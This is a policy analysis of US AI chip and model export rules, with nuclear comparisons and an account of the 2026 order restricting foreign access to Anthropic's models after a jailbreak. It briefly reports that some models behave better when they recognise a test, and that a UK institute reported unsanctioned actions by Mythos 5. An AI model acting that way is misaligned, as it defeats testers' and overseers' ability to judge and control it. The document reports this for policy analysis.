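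Taiwan's dependence on American nuclear fuel helped the United States influence its nuclear program. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about the program, most said that Taiwan had to accept them. Nuclear plants would soon produce half of Taiwan's electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel. American military protection was also at stake, but the officials were clearly worried about keeping the reactors running too.

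Sweden originally planned to use its nuclear energy program to help make plutonium for a bomb. It then found that reactors running on American enriched uranium were cheaper, partly because Washington kept the price low. Those reactors would come with American inspections and produce plutonium less suited to weapons. Sweden had other reasons to give up the bomb, but choosing these reactors made a bomb harder to get.

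Fuhrmann and Miller can both be partly right because they measure different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Such a country may gain trained scientists and a research reactor without coming to depend on anyone for electricity, so a cut-off would do it little harm. A cut-off would do much more harm to a country with several large power stations and no fuel plant of its own. On this reading, the riskiest thing to supply is knowledge that the buyer can keep using without the supplier.

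### Selling a technology or sharing a safety method

Whether a sale makes the world safer depends first on what the buyer would do without it. A country with no reactor cannot have a reactor accident, so a supplier that makes a country's first nuclear program possible creates the hazard it then helps to manage. If the country would otherwise have bought a less safe reactor elsewhere, the sale adds little capability and may well prevent an accident. Supporters of exports usually assume that the buyer would have bought elsewhere, which is right when several suppliers are willing to sell but wrong when only one country can provide the technology.

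The supplier also has to stay involved in how people use the technology, and the buyer needs a regulator and operators who will act on what they learn. Suppliers do not generally choose their customers with this in mind. Fuhrmann finds that governments have used civil nuclear assistance mainly to strengthen alliances and to support the enemies of their enemies, and a buyer chosen for those reasons won't necessarily run its plants well.

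Direct assistance is enough for much of safety practice. The operators' association and the help after Chernobyl show that foreign experts can teach procedures and report problems to each other without a sale. Sales are more useful for safety features that engineers build into the hardware, though a supplier could license a safer design without building the plant. Assistance also lasts only as long as someone pays for it, while a company that sells fuel and maintenance earns money from staying in contact.

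Sharing safety methods also carries risk. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Some safety methods also improve the product. For example, AI companies trained chatbots on human ratings partly to make them safer, and this also made them far more useful. A government that taught a rival this method would have helped it make its chatbots more useful as well as safer.

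RAND therefore suggests that, in talks with China, the United States may be safer discussing risk-management procedures or incident reporting than technical methods. Discussing these is closer to sharing the general idea of a safeguard than its design. A government can also share them with a country to which it sells no chips. Selling chips spreads very little safety practice, because the seller does not control which models the buyer trains on them or how carefully the buyer tests those models. A company that runs its own model for foreign customers delivers its safeguards with the product, so the case for commercial presence is stronger for access to models than for sales of chips.

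## What do American AI export rules ask of foreign buyers, and could they ask for safety?

American AI export rules mostly require foreign buyers to keep chips away from China and protect them from theft. Some of Washington's deals also require investment in the United States. Very few terms concern how buyers test AI models or report accidents. Washington could probably add such terms, because it already makes buyers report to it and can revoke their access. Checking compliance would be much harder, since counting a company's chips does not show how carefully it uses them.

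### Chip controls and the Diffusion Rule

Since October 2022, American companies have generally needed a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell advanced AI chips to China, as NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) explains. For years BIS normally refused to grant one. BIS said the controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture chips that are critical for military advantage. A Chinese developer could not get a license approved by testing its models more carefully, so the controls gave Washington no direct leverage over safety in China.

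In October 2023, BIS also restricted chips going to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The wording did not clearly cover renting, and Chinese companies began renting time on chips in data centers abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this demand to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as top importers of AI chips.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended the license requirement to the whole world, with terms that depended on the buyer's country. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the text, lists 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could import chips without a license if they promised not to pass them on. China and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed cut off. Every other country faced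 a national cap for 2025 to 2027, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A government could get up to twice as many by giving Washington formal assurances.

A company that wanted to build large data centers in a capped country could apply to become a "validated end user", whose chips did not count against the cap. By 2027 an approved company from outside the partner group could have installed the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in a single country, if its government had an arrangement with Washington. The company had to accept these terms:

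- **Chinese ties:** It had to show that it was free of Chinese control and did not depend on advanced Chinese chips, or on telecoms equipment that American regulators had listed as a security risk.
- **Reporting:** It had to give BIS an account of its chips twice a year, with a list of its customers. It also had to show that it could tell whether chips had left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.
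- **Physical security:** Its server rooms could have no windows, and each site needed a roving guard patrol or an intrusion alarm at all hours.
- **Cybersecurity:** An outside assessor had to certify every year that it met American government standards.

The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), these were models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, unless an open-weight model was already more capable. The rule extended to some weights that foreign companies produced on chips made with American technology. Under American nuclear agreements, Washington similarly keeps a right of consent over plutonium that forms in American fuel.

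In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and American allies had protested against the rule. No buyer had to meet its terms, so it is unclear how many would have accepted them.

### Deals with the Gulf and sales to China

The same month, President Trump announced AI agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The UAE planned a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi running on American chips. In return, it promised to fund or build American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own, and to bring its national security rules closer to Washington's to keep chips from being diverted. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300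 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Neither announcement made model testing a condition.

The Gulf states were probably open to demands at this point. G42's earlier break with Chinese firms suggests that Washington had a good deal of leverage. Washington used it to make demands about investment and security. A demand for incident reporting might have been less of a burden on the Emiratis than either of these.

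In January 2026 BIS also relaxed its policy toward China. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) says that officials would consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. Some of the conditions, set out in the Federal Register (2026), were meant to protect American customers. Sellers had to show that the sales would not delay American orders, and could ship no more than half as many of a chip to China as to users in the United States. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers and keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes this as a move from strict exclusion to "managed access", but none of these conditions was about safety.

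Press reports in March 2026 described a draft export rule that would have based buyers' requirements on the size of their orders. The requirements would have been light for small orders, but the largest might have needed security guarantees or investment in American data centers.

### The November 2026 rule

The rule BIS eventually issued took effect on November 19, 2026, and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they cannot buy. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if the supplier knows the center will provide more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country. TPP is the government's measure of a chip's computing power.

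Rhodium's figures for the Diffusion Rule make it possible to convert this into H100s:

790,000,000 TPP ÷ 50,000 chips = 15,800 TPP per H100

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750, citing TechCrunch. The threshold is low. If each H100 performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 760 of them would need about ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule began to control a model's weights. A Chinese company could still use them to adapt an existing model or run one for customers. A low threshold also makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from many small rentals, and BIS counts data centers together if they operate as a single system.

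Suppliers have to ask data centers about their customers. If a center cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use. The rule also applies after the sale. A data center in Germany that bought its chips for local customers would need a license before renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company. Centers that already rent above the threshold to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a license, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Services that only recommend products or content are exempt if the supplier reports them.

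Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license too, unless the recipient is an American company. BIS will consider how well each country enforces export controls and cooperates with Washington. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the UAE faces a license requirement with an exception for approved companies. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

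A court might strike down part of the rule. BIS had long advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to extend its authority to remote access. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), therefore doubts that BIS has the power to impose everything in the rule. Conditions on the sale of a chip seem easier to defend in court.

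### How much of this concerns safety?

The table sets out what the buyer or its supplier had to do in each case.

| Rule or deal | What it required | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 and 2023 | A license for sales to Chinese companies, which BIS normally refused | Denying China computing power |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | National caps, chip reports, secure data centers, no Chinese control, limits on moving weights | Preventing diversion and theft |
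| Gulf deals, 2025 | Investment in American data centers, protection against diversion, reports to Commerce | Investment and security |
| Chip sales to China, January 2026 | Screening of remote users, limits on volume, no delay to American orders | Preventing diversion and protecting American supply |
| Draft tiers, March 2026 | Security guarantees or investment for the largest orders | Investment and security |
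| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Checks on data center customers, licenses for large rentals to Chinese companies | Preventing diversion |

The Diffusion Rule came closest to addressing safety. BIS said at the time that companies willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations" would get access, and the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the rule was meant to encourage businesses abroad to adopt American standards. But nearly all the detailed terms concerned security, and none of the conditions on buyers' conduct required them to test models for dangerous behavior before release. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* likewise describes the rule as a broad attempt to prevent diversion and the theft of model weights.

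Guarding a model's weights does help safety somewhat, because anyone who steals them can remove the model's safeguards and misuse it. The cybersecurity standards that the rule adopted also cover reporting security incidents. Those would include a break-in at a data center, but not a chatbot helping a customer plan an attack while the data center was working normally.

One of the rule's demands had little to do with theft or diversion. Approved companies needed a credible plan for respecting human rights and had to ensure that nobody used the chips for censorship or unlawful surveillance. BIS was therefore willing to use chip exports to influence buyers' behavior. It could have added a condition on model testing in the same way, though BIS promised in the rule to add no further requirements for companies from the partner countries. The rule left more room for extra terms with companies from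 elsewhere.

The rules also concentrate on security for a practical reason. When BIS wanted secure data centers, it could cite a detailed American government standard and a list of accredited assessors, but it had no equally established standard for judging whether a company had tested an AI model well enough.

### Proposals to trade access for safety

In a 2024 Lawfare article, Cullen O'Keefe proposed trading access for safety under a plan called "Chips for Peace," after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member countries would regulate their own frontier AI developers to reduce risks to public safety and global security, share the benefits of AI with other members, and use export controls to keep countries outside the group from undercutting them. The United States would have to follow the rules too, and would find it hard to demand safety testing abroad if it did not require as much from American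 companies.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, relies more on the companies that own the chips. It proposes that cloud providers keep records of their largest customers, help governments verify what those customers do, and cut off those that break the rules. Most AI developers rent computing power, so a few providers could apply a safety rule to many developers. If chip licenses also carried the conditions Sam Winter-Levy lists, foreign governments could have a reason to set up safety institutes, and foreign data centers could have a reason to enforce the institutes' requirements.

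If Malaysia wanted a large supply of chips, Washington could make the licenses depend on a rule that any customer training a very large model in Malaysia must test it for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents to a Malaysian agency. The data center would collect proof of the tests, and an outside assessor would check its records every year. Both steps have precedents, since BIS already requires data centers to know who their customers are, and the Diffusion Rule would have required yearly outside assessments. Staffing the agency would be the hardest part, because Malaysia would need people who could tell a serious test from a superficial one.

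The size of the reward matters too. Under the Diffusion Rule, a government that gave no assurances still got its basic allocation, and giving them only made it eligible for extra chips. In the model from the first section, B was the value of at most 50,000 additional H100s over three years, and a country that had no use for them had no reason to agree. Making the whole supply conditional would raise B, but it would also make the demand look more like coercion and might lead to the same protests that helped end the Diffusion Rule.

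A formal agreement between governments could fix some of these weaknesses. Like a 123 agreement, it would settle the obligations before trade began, so buyers would know what Washington could ask for. American AI export policy changed direction in January 2025, May 2025, January 2026 and November 2026. A buyer that had paid for safety tests under one policy could easily have found that the next one did not reward such tests.

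### What a supplier can require, observe and withdraw

A supplier can attach conditions to almost any sale, but only some products let it see whether the buyer complies.

A chip exporter knows how many chips it sold and to whom. It can ask for inspections or fit the chips with a way to check their location, but it normally cannot see what they are computing. Even diversion can take a long time to investigate. The Commerce Department began looking into the Singapore-based data center company Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and later visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list by June 2025. A criminal investigation was still open in November 2026, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

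A cloud company knows who is renting its chips, how many they are using and for how long. It can often guess whether a customer is training a large model, because training keeps many chips busy together for weeks. It usually cannot read the customer's data, and customers would object if it tried. A government has less control if a foreign company owns the data center. Washington can threaten to refuse that company more chips, but only the company can shut off a customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends that data centers include in their contracts the right to audit customers and to suspend or terminate their service.

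A company that hosts its own model can see customers' requests and the model's responses, unless it has promised not to look. It can block dangerous requests and fix a newly discovered fault for every customer at once. The American government can cut off foreign customers with an order to one American company, as it did in June 2026. But the supplier carries out most of these safety practices itself. It learns a lot from hosting about how foreigners use its model, but doesn't learn how a foreign developer builds a rival one.

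Once a customer has downloaded a model's weights, the supplier can do little more than refuse to release the next version or sue if the customer breaks the terms of use.

| What is supplied | Terms the supplier can set | What it can observe | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Security, location, resale, customer checks | Sales, and location if it inspects or tracks the chips | Future chips, repairs and software updates |
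| Cloud computing | The same, plus rules for large training runs | Customers, amount of use, broad type of work | Access, immediately |
| Hosted model | Rules of use, with safeguards built in | Requests and answers | Access, immediately |
| Downloaded weights | A legal license | Almost nothing | Future versions only |

Of chips, cloud computing and hosted models, cloud computing may be the most useful for influencing safety practice abroad. Foreign developers train their own models on it, and the provider can require test results before a large training run or stop the run if something goes wrong. Selling chips gives the supplier less information. Hosting a model gives it a great deal, but not about foreign companies that train their own models.

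### How quickly a cut-off hurts

The strength of a threat to stop supply also depends on how soon the buyer would feel it. In a hypothetical example, a supplier cuts off four buyers on the same day, each starting with 100 units of service. The first uses a hosted model. The second owns chips that last five years and replaces 20 percent of them every year. The third runs a reactor that needs fuel every 18 months, and it is nine months from the next refueling with no spare fuel. The fourth has downloaded a model's weights and runs them on its own chips, which it can still replace.

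| Time since the cut-off | Hosted model | Reactor | Chips | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Six months | 0 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| One year | 0 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Two years | 0 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Five years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

After a cut-off, a chip buyer loses service much more slowly than a reactor owner or the user of a hosted model. If finding a new supplier took two years, the chip buyer would lose the equivalent of 0.4 years of full service, the reactor owner 1.25 years and the hosted-model user two years. But the hosted-model user can sometimes switch to another model within a month, and would then lose less than 0.1 years of service. Even a cut-off that takes effect immediately is a weak threat if the buyer can quickly replace what it lost.

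The example understates the leverage that chips provide because it ignores progress elsewhere. If the buyer's competitors doubled their computing power every year, they would go from 100 units to 400 in two years while the buyer fell to 60. That gap would badly hurt a company trying to build frontier models, but it might hardly affect a hospital using the chips to read scans.

A slow cut-off also lets the buyer wait for the supplier to change its mind. A government with chips that will last five years has good reason to expect American policy to change again before they wear out, which raises q, its chance of getting supplies without complying. But Washington could use a slow cut-off for a fairly small violation without causing an emergency, and could reverse it before it did much damage. Shutting off a hosted model that hospitals or banks rely on would be out of proportion to a late safety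 report, and buyers might not believe Washington would do it.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Chips and nuclear material are both physical goods that only a few suppliers can produce, so an exporter can count what it sells and inspectors can count it again later. The Diffusion Rule's twice-yearly chip reports resemble the IAEA's accounts of uranium and plutonium. The November rule resembles American controls on sending nuclear material to a third country, because both require the holder to get permission before letting a new party benefit from what it bought.

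The comparison is much weaker for what happens inside the data center. Plutonium missing from a storage site is evidence of diversion, but a data center could have every chip in place while its customer trained a dangerous model without testing it. Inspectors can also take samples at an enrichment plant that reveal how far the operator has enriched the uranium, whereas a chip carries no comparable trace of its past work. Model weights are even harder to account for, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

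The amount of computing power that matters also falls over time, because AI developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less. By contrast, the IAEA has for decades treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, then three years from now 760 H100s could do what takes about 6,100 today. BIS would have to keep lowering its threshold just to restrict the same capability, and would catch more ordinary businesses each time.

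The nuclear operators' peer reviews are a closer comparison for safety practice than IAEA inspections. AI companies could set up similar reviews of how developers test their models. But if the reports were confidential, as the nuclear reports are, they would give an exporting government little proof that a buyer had kept a safety promise.

Testers can try thousands of times to make an AI model do something dangerous, usually without harming anyone, whereas nobody can cause a meltdown to test a reactor's operators. An exporter could so ask for access to the finished model as well as paperwork about how the company made it. The tests would still miss some problems, partly because some models can recognize a test and behave better during it. The tests would also reveal little about a model that the company used internally and never showed to the testers.

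### Importers can set terms too

A country can influence how others build AI without exporting it. The European Union's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell their models in Europe. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and can order a model off the European market.

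American export rules mostly leave out these terms. The EU can ask for them because it has leverage over sellers rather than buyers. A seller that refuses could lose the European market, so it will comply if that market is worth more than the cost of testing and reporting. A company that has already tested a model for Europe has little reason to skip the tests elsewhere, so countries that didn't ask for them can also benefit.

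The EU's leverage is also limited, because a company can keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with one of its open-weight models, complaining that European rules were unclear. The law has little influence over a developer that neither sells in Europe nor plans to. Smaller countries have less to offer as markets, but those that host data centers can set terms for using their land and electricity. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would help the Malaysian authorities detect chip diversion. The authorities could also ask these companies which large models their customers are training and whether anyone has tested those models.

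## What happened when Washington cut off foreign access to two AI models in 2026?

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government required a license before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the requirement after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and promised to work more closely with American officials. Washington asked foreign governments for nothing in return for access, so they had no reason to change their safety practice. But the order interrupted safety testing abroad and gave American allies a reason to doubt that access would last.

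### From release to reversal

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic therefore gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a program for selected companies and institutions that use the model to protect their own systems.

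Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and the government learned of it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models running.

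Two weeks of daily talks followed. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Lutnick wrote again on June 26 to say that companies named in an annex, and their foreign employees, could use Mythos 5 without a license. A source told Reuters that the annex listed more than 100 companies and institutions, many of them from Glasswing. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

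Accounts differ on who regained access to Mythos 5. The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic was restoring global access to both models, and a banner on Anthropic's announcement, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), says that access to both "is now restored". But the body of the announcement says that only a set of American organizations had Mythos 5 again, and that the company was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners at home and abroad. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) gave the same account on July 2, so the narrower version is almost certainly right.

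| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public, worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | More than 100 approved American organizations, including their foreign staff |
| July 1 | The public, worldwide | Approved American organizations, with foreign partners still waiting |

By July 1, Anthropic no longer needed a license to give foreign partners Mythos 5, but they still did not have it because of an understanding between the company and the government.

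### Why the legal basis was new

Lutnick used an is-informed letter. He cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in an analysis on Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a license if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

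Commerce had never used export controls to restrict access to a running AI model. The Diffusion Rule covered a model's weights, but Anthropic's customers never receive those. They send requests to the company's servers and get answers back. BIS had advised since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export, so the order faced the same objection as the later rule on renting chips.

The order was also unusually broad. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick used it to impose a license requirement that covered foreigners of every nationality.

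Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's legal position plausible but doubted that it could justify a total ban. A control on the weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees but not its customers. The government could also argue that some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. That would support blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were not good enough to separate the dangerous ones from the rest. One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

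### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick told Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a company trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that the jailbreak could give someone a working cyber weapon. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused because it cared more about keeping its product on sale. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). The government's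 more general argument for acting quickly was that nobody can take back a dangerous capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof of harm may mean acting too late. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss this argument too easily (*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, 2026).

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaw was narrow and had exposed only minor software vulnerabilities that were already known. It later found in tests that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous behavior. Anthropic doubted that any company could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nearly all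 new releases would stop. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it took good tools away from defenders.

The main factual question was whether the jailbreak gave users the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous, or only what they could already get elsewhere. Anthropic's evidence is detailed, but the company wanted the order lifted. The government's letter gave no technical details, and officials had described their evidence to Anthropic only verbally when the order took effect. Anthropic also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they did, treating the jailbreak as an emergency is harder to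 justify.

Some critics suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk. The R Street Institute pointed out that the government had not placed similar controls on other models with the same capabilities. This criticism weakened somewhat on June 26, when OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, although only Anthropic had received an order.

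### Whose safety practice changed?

Anthropic changed its safety practice. It trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often than before. In his letter of June 30, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. The letter appears in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic's own list of commitments also includes giving the government early access to some new models and providing computing power for government testing.

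In the model from the first section, Washington had leverage over Anthropic because the company could expect to get its foreign customers back if it satisfied officials, and not otherwise. The order probably accounts for only some of what Anthropic promised. The company had been working with government testers for nearly two years, and it says its commitments partly reflect that work. The new classifier is the clearest result of the order.

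Foreign users got the new classifier too, since Anthropic built it into the version of Fable 5 that it offered worldwide. Washington had changed how people in other countries could use an American model without any foreign government's agreement. An order to fix the model at home would have had the same effect abroad, but Congress had passed no licensing law for frontier models, and an executive order of June 2 had made government testing before release voluntary. Officials instead used export law to settle what was largely a domestic dispute about safeguards. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick afterwards posted that they had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which sounds much more like a license for the model than a voluntary review.

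The order gave foreign governments no comparable reason to change. Britain could not have regained access by passing a testing law, nor Germany by requiring companies to report AI incidents. For them, p and q were both close to zero while the order lasted, so Washington had no leverage over their safety practice.

### What safety work abroad lost

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* reports that AISI lost access along with everyone else, including partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The EU had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it in early June, and the EU lost it days later. In July, Chatham House presumed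 that the EU would get it back, but Anthropic was then still discussing foreign partners with the US government.

The order may also have made the flaw harder to fix. Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers whose help Anthropic needed.

The damage was probably small. Key (2026) notes in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that Fable 5 had been available for only a few days and that few organizations had Mythos 5. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers had been studying the model and British hospitals had been piloting it, but none of them can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days.

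A longer ban would have done more harm to safety testing, because testers cannot find problems in a model they are not allowed to use. During the summer, AISI published a report on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, meaning actions it took without permission. The report suggests that AISI had regained access to the model by then, although some of the testing may have come before the order.

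In September AISI lost access again, this time without an export order. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic released the model on September 1 without first giving it to AISI for testing, the first time it had left the institute out. AISI's director told Parliament that no organization outside the United States had the model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their next models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that a senior US official defended the request as standing policy for every new frontier model. But only weeks earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy was new or officials were not applying it consistently.

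It is less clear why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* also attributes this to the White House's request. The Financial Times had earlier reported only that some British officials suspected American pressure, and Anthropic declined to comment.

The White House reportedly reversed its decision in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. On October 12 Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on other people's technology must be realistic about how long any arrangement will last, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

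The September dispute is better evidence about safety practice than the June order, because it was specifically about access for safety testing. Testing models is a large part of the British government's safety work, and AISI depends on American companies for models to test, so withholding one reduces that work immediately. American officials may have had a good reason to look at new models first, since a model with serious cyber capabilities is sensitive and each additional tester could increase the risk of a leak. But that is a security aim, and Washington gave up some safety to pursue it, including its own, because AISI might have found faults that American testers missed.

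### What allies asked for

Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to exempt Britain, but a source said there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that American officials indicated they were more likely to relax the order for everyone than for Britain alone. They later relaxed it for everyone in the case of Fable 5.

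The EU wanted a more general arrangement. European and American officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme that would let approved countries keep their access, but Washington made no commitment, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*. The idea came up again at the G7 summit in Évian, France, a few days after the order, but accounts of the summit conflict. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed such a mechanism as a way around the American block. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, says that they did not discuss the order and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. Neither source reports an agreement, and both could be right if the leaders talked about future access in general and avoided the dispute with Anthropic.

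A trusted-partner scheme could give Washington the leverage that the June order did not, if countries knew how to qualify. The United States might, for example, promise access to any country that had a working safety institute, protected the models it received and shared its test results. The reported talks were about which countries should have access, and there is no sign that they covered conditions like these.

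The American list of June 26 is a poor precedent. ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) quotes a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, as saying, "No one knows how these companies are picked." If Washington chose its foreign partners in the same way, they could not know what conditions to meet and would have good reason to spend their effort on lobbying instead of safety. Britain reportedly regained access in October after a minister lobbied for it, which would also have taught other governments that lobbying works.

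### Calls for independence

European politicians called for more European AI. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in the 2027 French presidential election, said that a country that relies on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". R Street Institute called the order an effective advertisement for building domestic alternatives.

Much of the policy that commentators linked to the order had begun before it. The European Commission proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package at the start of June. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) explains that one part, the Cloud and AI Development Act, aims to ensure that access to strategically important AI does not depend on the decisions of foreign states. The order may have helped the proposal politically but cannot have caused it. Canada also published an AI strategy that promised more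 sovereignty, but it came out in the same week as the order, too soon to be a response.

Some activity followed in Britain. A group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK announced an industry plan, without a government contract, to design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models, according to a summary on the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika, *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. In October Narayan was still arguing that Britain should develop more of its own technology. None of these steps was a budget, a signed contract or a law resulting from the US order.

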